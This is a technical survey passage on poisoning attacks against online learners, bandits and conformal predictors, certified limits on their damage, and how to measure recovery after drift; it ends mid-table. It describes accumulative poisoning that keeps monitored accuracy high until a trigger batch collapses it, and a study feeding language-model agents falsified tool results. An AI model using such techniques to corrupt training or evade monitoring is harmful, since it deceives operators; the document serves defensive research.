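On clean feedback, the learner has similar error rates on the two tasks. It makes at most one mistake in the easy task and at most one per feature in the hard task, or at most 1% of the million examples. The tasks differ in how much the learner learns from each item. In the hard task, a given feature appears on average once in 10,000 clean examples. By the time it appears again, the attacker has added a thousand items, each of which can shift all 10,000 weights a little. Strictly speaking, one poisoned item for every ten clean ones is not a low rate. But the example shows that clean error rates of about 0 on the easy task and at most 1% on the hard task can accompany poisoned error rates of at most 10% and at least 50%, respectively.

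Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on four real datasets. Online gradient descent reached high accuracy on all of them when the stream was clean. They then poisoned 10% of each stream at random positions and tested several filters. On breast cancer records with nine features, the clean examples quickly undid the poison's effect, but on film reviews with 100 features, attacks on the weaker filters caused more mistakes on clean reviews than there were poisoned items.

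The best filter overall rejects an input that lies too far from its class average along the line joining the two class averages. Wang and colleagues conclude that such defences work well when the data have few dimensions and the classes are well separated, but less well when the data have many dimensions and the classes are close together. Their filters computed the class averages from an initial set of clean data that the attacker could not alter, and an operator may not have such a set.

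### Damage can build up while accuracy holds

Even an operator who measures clean accuracy after every update can miss an attack in preparation. Let L(θ) be the loss on clean validation data, and let g be the gradient that the learner computes from the next batch. After one update the loss is approximately

L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η ∇L(θ) · g

Normally the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, so their inner product is positive and the update lowers the loss. An attacker can try to move the weights to a point where L(θ) is still low but the inner product is strongly negative. The next update then raises the loss sharply, even if its batch is clean. Accuracy at the current weights doesn't show whether the inner product is positive or negative.

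Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, tested a two-stage attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They first trained an image classifier on clean data for 20,000 updates. They then applied 1,000 poisoned updates, designed to make the model sensitive to one particular "trigger" batch while keeping its accuracy up, followed by a single update on the trigger batch. In the best-known run, the poisoned updates lowered accuracy only from 83.38% to 82.09%, and the update on the trigger batch, which was itself clean, then lowered it to 27.66%. Without the preparation, a single poisoned update lowered accuracy only to 72.07%.

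That run simulated federated learning, in which many devices compute model updates and send them to a central server. The attacker altered the updates directly, which is a stronger attack than falsifying data. When Pang and colleagues limited the attacker to small changes to the pixels of the training images, the damage was much smaller. The largest drop at the trigger was 12 points, against just under 3 for the same kind of trigger without preparation.

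By the paper's count, poisoned updates made up 4.76% of all the data. But every item was poisoned during the preparation, so a rule that capped the poisoned share in every stretch of the stream would have excluded this attack. Pang and colleagues also ran the pixel attack with a smaller share of each batch poisoned. In the stronger version of the attack, the drop at the trigger was 12.0 points with every item poisoned and still 6.2 points with one item in ten poisoned.

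Two years later, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, repeated the pixel attack and tested defences against it. The accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were as follows.

| Test | Before the attack | After preparation | After the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, altered model updates | 83.4 | 82.1 | 27.7 |
| Pang and colleagues, altered pixels, largest drop | 83.4 | 81.3 | 69.4 |
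| Zhu and colleagues, no defence | 86.3 | 75.7 | 50.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues, gradient clipping | 86.3 | 79.7 | 75.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues, their own defence | 86.3 | 81.2 | 77.3 |

The replication confirmed that the trigger does harm. Accuracy fell by 25 points, about twice the largest drop in the original pixel tests. The evidence that the attack stays hidden was weaker, because the undefended model had already lost more than ten points before the trigger, enough to set off a monitor with the 80% floor that Pang and colleagues had given as an example. The preparation was better hidden in another test in the same paper, where accuracy was 81.4% before the trigger and 51.3% after it. How well the attack hides seems to depend a good deal on the set-up.

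Zhu and colleagues' defence keeps an old copy of the model and compares the old and current models' outputs on each new image. The attacker tunes the poisoned images to the current model, so the two models tend to disagree more about them than about clean images, and the learner corrects the images with the most disagreement. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of every update, is far simpler and came within about two points of this defence. In the original study, very tight clipping would have kept accuracy after the trigger at 81% instead of 28%. But Pang and colleagues found that clipping also slows learning on clean data.

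A degradation curve can miss most of the damage if measurement stops too early. In the federated run, a tester who stopped just before the trigger would have recorded an accuracy loss of 1.3 points, but one update later the loss was 55.7 points. A run should therefore continue past the end of the suspected poisoning, and its results should include the lowest accuracy reached. Even these measurements would reveal the attack to an operator only after accuracy had collapsed.

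### The score may be poisoned too

So far the experimenter has had clean data to test on. An operator often has only the feedback that the learner itself receives.

Suppose a spam filter is always wrong on 5% of messages, and the feedback on exactly those messages is always flipped. The filter and the feedback agree every time. Reported accuracy is 100% and true accuracy is 95%. In general, if a filter is wrong on a share e of messages, the feedback is flipped on a share f, and both happen together on a share b, then

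reported error = e + f − 2b

because the filter disagrees with the feedback when exactly one of them is wrong. With 5% of the feedback flipped, three filters would score as follows.

| Filter | True accuracy | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on exactly the flipped 5% | 95% | 100% |
| Wrong on 5%, unrelated to the flips | 95% | 90.5% |
| Always right | 100% | 95% |

An operator who chose by the reported figure would reject the perfect filter in favour of the one that the attacker had corrupted.

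The learner's errors can coincide closely with the flipped labels because it is trained and later graded on the same feedback. Suppose an advertiser's accounts mark all of its junk mail as wanted, and that mail makes up 5% of the total. A good learner will pick up the pattern and let the mail through, and each message it lets through will count as a success.

By the formula, reported and true error differ by at most f, so the overall score is close to correct when the poisoned share is low. If reported accuracy is 100% and up to 5% of the feedback is flipped, true accuracy is at least 95%. But for people who receive the advertiser's mail, the filter is wrong on every one of those messages. A small trusted sample can help reveal such errors. If the filter is wrong on 5% of all messages, a reliable person who checks 59 drawn at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

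In bandit problems, the gap between a learner's performance on the received rewards and on the honest ones is likewise at most the corruption budget C, as Lykouris and colleagues point out. In the restaurant example, C is 177 over a million rounds, so the site's reported average of 0.6 is almost exactly right. The average still doesn't reveal the failure, because it contains no honest information about the restaurant that the learner dropped.

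In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave language-model agents mathematical problems and tools such as calculators and equation solvers. They kept the two kinds of feedback separate by secretly replacing one tool result with a plausible wrong one in some trials, but always grading the final answer against the true solution. The agents did not learn from one problem to the next, so the experiment tests trust in false feedback within a single task. With no instruction to check their work, the two models scored as follows.

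| Model | Clean trials | Corrupted trials | 95% interval, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 of 28 (100%) | 21 of 29 (72.4%) | 55.2–86.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 of 31 (100%) | 22 of 27 (81.5%) | 66.7–96.3% |

The perfect clean scores did not show how the models would cope with a false result. They are also imprecise, since 28 successes in 28 trials are consistent with a true failure rate of 10%. All the counts come from the same 31 problems and exclude trials in which the agent never called the corrupted tool, as well as a few that ended without a formal answer. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi write that the weaker model suffers substantially more from corruption, but the two intervals overlap so widely that the difference could easily be due to chance.

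When a prompt made the agents reconsider before the final submission, both models solved every corrupted problem (28 of 28 and 27 of 27). The test was lenient because most of the problems were easy enough to solve without a tool, and only one tool call was false in each trial. An agent that repeated the call received the correct value, which happened in 11 of the 55 trials. When checking was optional, the agents often skipped it. Across both models, agents offered a fresh reviewer solved all 37 corrupted problems on which they made any check, but only 6 of the 17 on which they made none. The agents chose when to check, so part of this difference may reflect which errors were easy to spot.

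These agents carry nothing over from one problem to the next, so their expected accuracy must fall in a straight line as the share of corrupted problems rises. If a tool gave a false result on 5% of problems, Haiku's expected accuracy would be 98.6%, the weighted average of its clean and corrupted scores. An online learner's accuracy can drop suddenly as the poisoning rate rises, because each poisoned item changes the model used on all later items.

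## How much damage can be ruled out by proof?

For bandit problems, the first certificates (proved limits on the damage) cover every attacker with a corruption budget of at most C. A certificate for a budget of 177 must hold for the competitor's early fakes, which left the restaurant site with 200,000 fewer satisfied diners, and for every other attack within that budget.

### Wider margins for a known budget

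The simplest repair is to widen the margins that the learner puts around each average. An attacker with budget C can shift the average of n rewards by at most C/n, so the new margin is

w(n) = √(L/n) + C/n

with L as before. Lykouris and colleagues prove that with this margin the best arm survives with probability 1 − δ, and that the learner drops every worse arm after at most (36L + 6C)/Δ² tries.

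Suppose the operator of the restaurant site assumes a budget of at most 200. Under the competitor's attack, and ignoring random scatter, the learner now correctly drops the worse restaurant after about 6,500 tries of each, so the site loses about 1,300 satisfied diners instead of 200,000. But the margins are just as wide when nobody attacks, so the loss on clean feedback rises from about 400 to about 1,040. The operator also has to guess C, and the proof no longer holds if the guess is too low.

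### Layers that receive less of the corruption

Lykouris and colleagues avoid most of the extra regret on clean feedback by running two copies of the learner, a fast one with ordinary margins and a slow one with slightly wider margins. In each round the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. The attacker must commit to the corruption before this draw, so he cannot aim it at the slow copy. On average, the slow copy receives only one unit of corruption in total. With probability 1 − δ, it receives at most ln(1/δ) + 3 while it is still comparing arms, which is 7.6 for δ = 1%, whatever the value of C. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy must drop it too.

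The full algorithm doesn't need a guess at C. It runs about log₂ T copies, called layers, or 20 for a million rounds, and uses layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). When one layer drops an arm, all the faster layers drop it too. This can leave a faster layer with no arms if it had already wrongly dropped the best one, and the learner then follows the fastest layer that still has some. For the two restaurants and an attack with a budget of 200, some of the layers look like this.

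| Layer | Share of rounds | Average corruption received | Rounds needed to tell the restaurants apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 100 | about 11,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 12.5 | about 90,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 0.8 | about 1.4 million |

The last column assumes clean feedback. Each layer's margin has an extra term that absorbs about 23 units of corruption, so layer 4 is very probably reliable here, and it drops the worse restaurant after a little over 90,000 rounds. Until then, the attacker may have caused the faster layers to send visitors to the worse restaurant, which loses at most about 19,000 satisfied diners. If he doubles his budget, layer 5 has to drop the worse restaurant instead, which takes twice as long and doubles the loss, so the loss grows in proportion to C.

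The theorem states this for k arms. With probability 1 − δ, the regret is at most of the order of

Σₐ [k C log(kT/δ) + log T] · log(kT/δ) / Δ(a)

where the sum runs over all arms but the best and Δ(a) is how far arm a falls short of it. With C = 0, the bound is worse than that of the standard UCB algorithm by a factor of log T. The learner needs to know the number of rounds, but not C.

The formula is more useful for showing how the bound scales than for calculating its value. For the restaurant site with a budget of 200, and with the unstated constant set to 1, it gives a bound of about 730,000 lost diners, but the site cannot lose more than 200,000 even if it sends everybody to the worse restaurant.

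### An additive cost of corruption

In that bound, C is divided by the gap Δ(a), so corruption costs most when the arms are hard to tell apart. Gupta and colleagues removed this dependence with an algorithm called BARBAR, whose regret is at most of the order of

kC + Σₐ (log T / Δ(a)) · log((k/δ) log T)

The improvement is largest when the gaps are about √(k/T), the standard hard case. BARBAR then tolerates a budget of about √(T/k) while keeping regret of the same order as on clean feedback, up to logarithmic factors. For two arms and a million rounds, that budget is about 700.

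BARBAR works in epochs, each up to about four times as long as the one before. Within each epoch it picks arms at random, with probabilities proportional to 1/(estimated gap)², using only the previous epoch's estimates. It never permanently drops an arm. Because the picks are random, an arm that gets a tenth of them also gets about a tenth of the corruption. Corruption totaling C in an epoch of N rounds therefore shifts every arm's average by about C/N, however rarely BARBAR picks that arm. In the proof, the influence of old corruption on the gap estimates shrinks eightfold per epoch. The epochs grow only about fourfold, so the loss from a given piece of corruption halves with each epoch and adds up to a fixed multiple of that corruption's size.

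The factor k comes from the algorithm itself. Suppose one arm always pays 1 and the others pay nothing, and the attacker makes the good arm pay nothing for a whole epoch. BARBAR then loses everything it had learned about the gaps. In the next epoch it tries each arm about C times, which adds about (k − 1)C to its regret. Gupta and colleagues removed the factor in special cases, such as when the learner is given C or the average reward of the best arm, but left open whether another algorithm could avoid it in general.

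The published version of BARBAR also starts slowly. Its proof uses a constant of 1,024, so the restaurant site would try each restaurant about 10,600 times in the first epoch. The competitor's 221 fakes barely matter in an epoch that long. But on clean feedback, BARBAR would lose about 80,000 satisfied diners over the first million visitors, while ordinary elimination loses 400. Over a billion visitors, it would lose about 400,000 out of a possible 800 million, which an operator might well accept. With all the constants from the proof, the bound for a million visitors is about two billion lost diners. A smaller constant would probably work better in practice, but the theorem would no longer cover it.

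### What no learner can avoid

By the argument in the previous section, an attacker with budget C can make any learner that is optimal on clean data incur regret on the order of C. The exact theorem, from Lykouris and colleagues, applies to every learner whose clean regret on two arms is at most a constant times log T/Δ. For any exponents 0 < a < b < 1, some attack with a budget C between Tᵃ and Tᵇ causes such a learner regret on the order of C with constant probability.

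This result concerns regret on the rewards after tampering, and a learner can avoid it by giving up some performance on clean data. Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, has regret of order √T on those rewards, whatever the attacker's budget C. Over a million rounds, that is on the order of 1,000, even if C is 50,000.

There is no such exception when loss is measured on the honest rewards, because an attacker with any budget can make a good and a bad arm look alike, as in the first section. If one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the attacker makes both appear to give 0 for the first C rounds, then the learner loses at least C/2 on average for at least one choice of which arm is good. This holds for every learner, including one that knows C and one that performs badly on clean data.

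The two kinds of regret differ by at most C, so an upper bound on one that grows in proportion to C also holds for the other, with a different constant. This applies to the bounds for the layered algorithm and BARBAR. Exp3's √T guarantee does not extend to the other kind of regret, because a difference of 50,000 is far larger than a bound of 1,000.

### Stronger guarantees against weaker attackers

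The bandit bounds are weak partly because they let the attacker choose which rounds to corrupt. Gupta and colleagues show that ordinary arm elimination is robust if the attacker can corrupt each round only with a fixed probability ε, independently of the other rounds. He can then shift an arm's average from μ to (1 − ε)μ + εq, where he chooses q between 0 and 1. This can reverse the order of two arms only if their gap is at most ε/(1 − ε). At 5% poisoning, the learner therefore ends up with an arm at most 0.053 worse than the best one. Apart from losses during learning, the site loses at most 5.3 satisfied diners per hundred visitors, and none if the gap is 0.2.

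The same arithmetic applies to votes between two answers from a language model. If an adversary controls a random 5% of the votes, they can reverse the majority only when fewer than 52.7% of the honest voters prefer the better answer. In both cases, the certificate changes gradually with ε, and the learner does not need to know ε.

Another favourable case is an attacker who can act only at the start. Gupta and colleagues consider corruption confined to the first C rounds, with C unknown, and have the learner start afresh at rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Each restart is a complete rollback that discards honest feedback as well as fake. In the restaurant example, the competitor finishes by round 442, and the restart at round 512 removes all his influence. The site loses about 3,600 satisfied diners over the million visitors, mostly because it has to relearn the same thing after each restart.

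The guarantee holds only once the attack is over. A competitor who knows the schedule can save his fakes for the last restart, at round 524,288, and spoil the remaining 476,000 rounds. The loss is then about 95,000 diners for the same budget of 177 fakes.

### Prediction sets with false error reports

Conformal prediction gives a set of candidate answers that should contain the right one with a chosen frequency. In the online version, the learner adjusts the size of the sets using reports of past errors. Each candidate has a score between 0 and B that measures how badly it fits, such as 1 minus the model's probability for it. The set contains every candidate whose score is at most a threshold r. The learner raises r by η(1 − α) after a reported miss and lowers it by ηα after a reported hit, where α is the target error rate and η sets the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the steps are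 0.045 up and 0.005 down, which balance when one report in ten is a miss.

If all reports are true, the miss rate over T rounds differs from α by at most (B + η)/(ηT). This holds for any sequence of data, even one with drift or one that an adversary has chosen. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, extended the bound to the case where some of the reports are false. Let F be the number of hits that arrive as misses and M the number of misses that arrive as hits. Then the miss rate differs from α by at most

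(B + η)/(ηT) + |F − M|/T + max{αM, (1 − α)F}/T

The first term is the old bound. The second measures the imbalance between false misses and false hits, since one of each cancels out. The third allows for false reports pushing the threshold outside the range of the scores.

With a target error of 0.1, 10,000 rounds, 100 false error reports, a score range of 1 and a step size of 0.05, the terms are 0.0021, 0.0100 and 0.0090. They add up to 0.0211, so the true miss rate lies between 7.9% and 12.1%.

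The actual range is narrower, because the bound counts some of the damage twice. The proof starts from an exact identity:

miss rate = α − (F − M)/T + (r_end − r_start)/(ηT)

In the example, the 100 false reports lower the miss rate by 0.01 through the middle term. They can also leave the threshold as high as about 5.5 at the end of the run, which raises the last term and pushes the miss rate back up. Either a false report has already led to larger sets and fewer misses, or its effect is still stored in the threshold. If the threshold starts at 0, the true miss rate must lie between 9.0% and 10.1%.

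The filtering repair ignores a report when the learner can work out the outcome for itself, and uses that outcome instead. When r is at or above B, the set contains every possible answer and cannot miss. When r is below 0, the set is empty and must miss. With this repair, the threshold stays close to the range from 0 to B, the third term vanishes, and the second counts only the false reports that arrive while r is inside the range. In the example, the bound falls from 0.0211 to at most 0.0121.

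Most of this improvement comes from how the limit is proved, since the identity gives nearly the same limit without filtering. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone note that the two general bounds do not show that filtering always helps. Filtering can worsen the imbalance if it removes false hits and leaves the false misses they would have cancelled. More clearly, filtering makes the sets more useful. A threshold of 5.5 needs about 900 consecutive hits to fall back to 1, and until then the learner returns every possible answer. With the filter, the threshold never exceeds 1.045, so it needs at most about nine hits.

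Random flips do not cancel either, because hits are more common than misses and so produce more false reports. If each report is flipped with probability p and the true miss rate is e, the reported rate is e(1 − p) + (1 − e)p. The learner steers this towards α, which gives

e = (α − p)/(1 − 2p)

With a target of 10% and p = 5%, the true miss rate settles at 5.6%. At p = 10% it reaches zero, but only because the learner returns nearly every possible answer. In tests on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the unfiltered sets did grow towards all 100 labels. Filtering made them much smaller, although they still contained the right answer more often than the target required.

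A second repair in the same paper estimates p and corrects for it. In the tests, the learner used 50 rounds as probes, returning a full or an empty set and checking the report against the outcome it already knew. This brought the miss rate close to the target. If p is constant and below one half, the remaining error tends to zero as the run and the number of probes grow. But an adversary who can see the sets can recognise the probes, report truthfully on those and lie on the rest. The correction is therefore much better suited to a noisy channel than to a deliberate attack.

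### Attackers who adapt as the model learns

The certificates so far apply to learners that keep a few averages or a single threshold. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for any learner with an update rule θ′ = F(θ, z), where θ denotes the current parameters and z the next item. With probability ε the attacker chooses z from a set of allowed items, and otherwise z is an honest sample. The attacker sees the whole run so far and can tailor each item to the current θ.

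From the attacker's side this is a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. The state is θ, the action is the poisoned item, and the update rule together with ε gives the probabilities of the next state. The attacker wants to maximise the long-run average of some loss ℓ(θ). To bound that average, one picks any function λ(θ) and finds a number c such that

E[λ(θ′)] + ℓ(θ) − λ(θ) ≤ c

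for every θ and every allowed poisoned item. The average loss is then at most c, whatever the attacker does. To see why, add the inequality up over T rounds. The λ terms cancel except for the first and the last, and these stop mattering once one divides by T. The function λ acts as a record of damage in store, so that an attack which causes little loss now but prepares a large loss later still counts in full. Any λ gives a valid limit, and the optimisation consists in finding the λ that makes c smallest.

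The restaurant score from the first section shows how tight the bound can be. Let η be 0.1, let honest ratings have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and let the attacker control a random 5% of the ratings. Let u = θ − 0.8 be the score's error and u² the loss. The function λ = 6u² − 0.32u gives c = 0.0040. Always sending zeros produces an average loss of 0.0037, compared with 0.0005 without poison. So even an attacker who watches every update and plans ahead can cause an average loss at most 8% higher than one who always sends zeros.

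For larger problems, Bose and colleagues also restrict λ to quadratic functions. For estimating an average, this leaves a convex problem that a computer can solve reliably. Linear classifiers need further approximations, which keep the limit valid but make it looser. The loss for these classifiers is the hinge loss, which is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so its average is also an upper limit on the error rate. A certificate above 1 is of little use, because a classifier with all its weights at zero has a hinge loss of exactly 1.

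The certificates were tested on pairs of image classes, such as handwritten 1s and 7s, with poisoned shares of 1% to 5%. A standard network had first reduced each image to 30 numbers. The three attacks tried were flipped labels, a single large gradient step and a series of small ones. At each poisoned share, the best attack did less damage than the certificate allowed. The damage from the worst possible attack lies between those two values, and the gap could mean either that the attacks were weak or that the approximations were loose.

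The certificate also helps choose a learner's settings. Bose and colleagues picked the step size and the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights, by minimising the clean loss plus a multiple of the certificate. They tuned them on other pairs of digits, because an operator usually does not know the honest distribution of a new stream in advance. They applied the same method to a model trained on human ratings from the HelpSteer dataset to predict how helpful people will find a chatbot's answers. With badly chosen settings, that model was vulnerable both according to the certificate and in the attacks.

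The paper reports that, for estimating an average, adding random noise to every update protected the learner much better than no defence. This is puzzling because the update is linear and the loss is the squared error, so independent noise only adds its own variance. An attacker who sees the whole run can account for the noise and do the same damage as before. In the paper's own formulas, more noise raises both the clean loss and the certificate, so the best amount should be zero. The reported gain may have come from the particular attacker in the simulation.

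### The limits at a poisoned share of 5%

The table applies the certificates to the examples above, with a million rounds for the bandits and 10,000 for the prediction sets.

| Certificate | Attacks covered | What must be known | Limit at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered elimination, BARBAR | Any timing, total budget C | Number of rounds | None of any use |
| Ordinary elimination | Each round corrupt with probability ε | Number of rounds | 5.3 diners lost per 100 visitors, plus the cost of learning |
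| Online conformal prediction | Any false reports | Score range, number of false reports | True error between 5.0% and 15.2%, for a target of 10% |
| Bose and colleagues | Each item poisoned with probability ε, content adapted to the model | ε, honest distribution, allowed items | Average squared error of 0.0040 |

In the first row, 5% of a million rounds allows a budget of up to 50,000. The layered algorithm would have to rely on layer 12, which needs about 23 million rounds to tell the restaurants apart. The conformal limit uses the exact identity, and its upper end is the case where an attacker hides 500 real errors. This limit is informative, but an error rate of 15% instead of 10% could still be serious in, say, a medical application.

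The second and fourth rows give much better limits because they assume the attacker cannot group his fakes. A cap on the poisoned share of the whole run is not enough to justify these two certificates, since the competitor's early fakes were only 0.022% of the feedback. The operator also needs a reason to believe that the poison is spread out, such as each item coming from a user drawn at random from a large population.

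Only the conformal bound makes no assumption about the honest data, so it still holds when the distribution of that data changes. The certificate of Bose and colleagues requires a fixed honest distribution, and in the bandit theorems real changes count as corruption. If a chef leaves and the better restaurant's average falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the change adds about 0.4 to C each round and uses up a budget of 200 within 500 rounds.

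## How should recovery time after drift be measured?

Recovery time is the time from the start of the drift until excess loss falls to a chosen tolerance h and stays there. When a restaurant's chef leaves, for example, the operator will want to know how long a good learner takes to lower the restaurant's score. Measuring recovery time requires knowing when the drift began and what loss was attainable afterwards, but records of a system in use rarely contain either.

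### Recovery analysis

Shaker and Hüllermeier (2015), in *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-Stationary Data Streams*, got round this by building the drift themselves out of real data. They start with two stationary streams, A and B, that have the same kinds of inputs and answers. A might consist of quality scores for red wines, and B of quality scores for white wines. If only one dataset is available, B can be a copy of A with the labels reversed. Shuffling each dataset removes any drift it already had. A third stream, C, then moves from A to B. At step t, its next item comes from A with probability

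λ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(4(t − t₀)/w))

and otherwise from B. This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, with its midpoint at t₀ and a width set by w. At half a width before the midpoint, 88% of the items still come from A. At half a width after it, only 12% do. The formula in Shaker and Hüllermeier's earlier conference paper of the same title (2013) lacks the factor 4, so the same w gives a drift four times as slow there.

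The experimenter trains the same learner separately on each stream and plots three accuracy curves. The curve for A shows how well the learner does before the drift. The curve for B shows its accuracy when it has seen only the new kind of data. Shaker and Hüllermeier treat this accuracy as the ceiling for recovery. The curve for C normally starts at A's level, drops during the drift and climbs towards B's level.

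Two numbers summarise the drop. The first is

duration = (t₂ − t₁) / T

where t₁ is the step at which C's curve falls below 95% of A's, t₂ is the step at which it regains 95% of B's, and T is the length of the stream. The second is the maximum relative loss, which is the largest value over the run of

(S(t) − C(t)) / S(t)

where S(t) is the lower of the A and B curves at step t. Suppose the learner's accuracy is 0.90 on A and 0.80 on B. On a mixed stream of 10,000 items, its accuracy falls below 0.855 at step 4,100, sinks to 0.40 and regains 0.76 at step 4,700. The duration is 0.06 and the maximum relative loss is 0.5. On a stream twice as long, the duration would be 0.03, although the learner still took 600 steps, so the number of steps is worth reporting too.

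The duration starts when accuracy drops, which can be well after the drift begins. It also includes time that no learner could avoid. If a task has perfectly predictable labels and B reverses them, then at the midpoint of the drift each input is equally likely to carry either label, so no classifier can be right more than half the time. The best classifier for the current mixture has an accuracy of λ or 1 − λ, whichever is larger, and this stays below 95% for about 1.47w steps. With w = 1,000 and 10,000 items, even an optimal learner would have a duration of 0.147.

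Excess loss avoids this problem, because the reference model faces the same mixture. Shaker and Hüllermeier instead plot a lower limit on the attainable accuracy,

max { λ(t) α\*, (1 − λ(t)) β\* }

where α\* and β\* are the levels at which the A and B curves flatten out. An operator could reach this limit by using the better of the two finished models at each step, even if that model got every item from the other stream wrong.

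Shaker and Hüllermeier's 2015 case study included 683 breast-cancer records, with the labels reversed in the second stream. Only one learner, IBLStreams, recovered well. It stores past examples and predicts from them directly, so it can adapt by deleting old ones. Two tree-based learners never recovered, apparently because the stream ended before they could rebuild their trees. One of them, an adaptive Hoeffding tree, did recover when the labels of 8,124 mushroom records were reversed. The datasets differ in more than length, but the breast-cancer result is best read as a lower limit on the trees' recovery time. It doesn't show that they would have failed on a longer stream.

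### Which level must the learner reach?

Suppose a learner had an accuracy of 0.90 before a sudden drift, and the best attainable accuracy afterwards is 0.80. Reading its accuracy every ten steps, starting at step 10, gives

0.40, 0.60, 0.77, 0.70, 0.74, 0.77, 0.78, 0.79, 0.80

The recovery time depends heavily on the rule.

| Rule | Required accuracy | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| First reading at 95% of the new attainable level | 0.76 | 30 steps |
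| Same level, with no lower reading afterwards | 0.76 | 60 steps |
| Error at most 0.02 above the attainable minimum, and no higher afterwards | 0.78 | 70 steps |
| 95% of the level before the drift | 0.855 | Never |

The last rule counts the learner as a failure even though it ends at the best attainable accuracy. When drift makes the task easier, comparing the learner with its accuracy before the drift can instead make it look recovered too early. If the attainable accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.98, a learner at 0.76 has regained 95% of its old accuracy but still makes twelve times as many errors as necessary.

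The attainable level depends on the reference model. In recovery analysis, the reference is the same learner trained on B alone, so each learner has its own target. A learner that can reach only 0.60 counts as recovered at 0.57, while one that can reach 0.90 counts as unrecovered at 0.80. This is reasonable for measuring how much the old data still reduce a learner's performance, but deciding which learner to deploy calls for a common reference.

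A threshold set as a percentage of ceiling accuracy also allows a different increase in errors at different ceilings. If the ceiling is 0.80, the 95% rule allows an error of 24% instead of 20%. If the ceiling is 0.99, it allows 5.95% instead of 1%, nearly six times as many errors. A tolerance on excess loss, such as two extra errors per hundred items, allows the same increase at both ceilings.

The right tolerance h depends on the application, but the choice can reverse a ranking. For example, consider the restaurant score from the first section after the new chef lowers the average rating from 0.8 to 0.4 and makes the ratings more erratic. With h = 0.01 and the excess loss averaged over many runs, a score with step size 0.1 recovers after about 11 ratings and one with step size 0.01 after about 105. With h = 0.001, the slower score recovers after about 230 ratings, but the faster one never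 does, because random scatter alone keeps its average excess loss at about 0.0024. An experimenter should therefore check that each learner meets the tolerance on a long stream without drift. Otherwise, a learner may be recorded as "not recovered" only because it was never that accurate.

### How long must it stay there?

In the trace above, accuracy first crossed the threshold at step 30, with a reading of 0.77, but then fell to 0.70, and the lasting crossing came 30 steps after the first. Requiring that no later reading fall below the threshold is also unsatisfactory, because the result depends on when the experimenter stops. A run of 90 steps would miss a dip at step 200.

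One solution is to fix a holding period before the experiment. With a holding period of 30 steps, the recovery time in the trace is still 60 steps, and the experimenter can confirm it at step 90. The recovery time should end when the holding period starts, because otherwise a longer holding period would make every learner look slower.

Noise can also make a strict holding rule fail. A learner whose true accuracy is 0.80 gets 75 or fewer right in about 13% of blocks of 100 items, so its measured accuracy would often fall below 0.76 even after a complete recovery. The experimenter can use more test items per reading or allow a stated share of readings to miss the level.

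Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, build such an allowance into the definition itself. They study models that keep adapting after deployment without seeing any labels. A single shift occurs at the start, and the distribution then stays fixed. The recovery complexity τ(h, δ) is the smallest t such that

P(excess loss at step u > h) ≤ δ for every step u ≥ t

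The tolerance h is ε in their notation. With h = 0.02 and δ = 5%, the learner has recovered at the first step from which the chance of an excess loss above 0.02 stays at or below 5%. This probability covers the randomness in both the data and the algorithm, so unlike a duration read from a single curve, τ describes the learner in a given situation rather than in one run.

Zhou and colleagues argue that average performance is a poor substitute for recovery time because it can hide long periods of bad performance. Suppose one learner has an excess loss of 0.5 for 100 steps and none for the next 9,900, while another has an excess loss of 0.005 throughout. Both average 0.005, but with a tolerance of 0.01, the first takes 100 steps to recover and the second is within tolerance from the start.

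Recovery complexity can also hide how failures are distributed across runs, because it limits the chance of failure at each step separately. A learner that exceeds the tolerance at a random 5% of steps satisfies δ = 5%, and so does one that recovers permanently in 95% of runs and never recovers in the rest. If the first learner's failures are independent, it has a 0.6% chance of staying within the tolerance for 100 steps in a row, whereas the second does so in 95% of runs. Experimenters should therefore also report how long each run spends above the tolerance.

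The reference in this definition is fairly lenient, since it is the task loss of the model that minimises the unlabelled training signal within a limited distance of the starting model. A learner can match that model and still do much worse than one retrained on labels. Recovery complexity is also hard to estimate. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate at a single step is at most 5% requires 59 runs without a failure, and no experiment can cover every later step. The definition is more useful for theorems, which the next section covers.

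### Separating the fall from the recovery

Two learners can take equally long to recover even if one loses much more performance than the other. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore report three quantities for reinforcement learning agents. The first is the immediate impact, which is the change in performance from the last observation before the shift to the first one after it. The second is the lowest performance in a fixed window after the shift. The third is the recovery time, which runs from the shift until performance reaches a fixed target at or after its lowest point.

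Starting the search at the lowest point excludes some false recoveries, but not all. In the trace above, the lowest reading is 0.40 at step 10. With a target of 0.76, the recovery time is therefore 30 steps, and the later fall to 0.70 does not change it. If accuracy had fallen to 0.35 at step 40 instead, the rule would have excluded the crossing at step 30.

Wibowo and colleagues tested three standard algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, on a 30 × 30 grid in which an agent must find a goal. After 250 attempts, or episodes, they changed one aspect of the task and continued training for another 150. The success rate at each point is averaged over the previous 50 episodes, and the target is 0.90. Below are some of the results, averaged over five runs.

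| Algorithm and change | Success before | Immediate impact | Lowest success | Success at the end | Recovery time (episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, view displaced by one cell | 0.958 | −0.016 | 0.168 | 0.612 | 127.6 |
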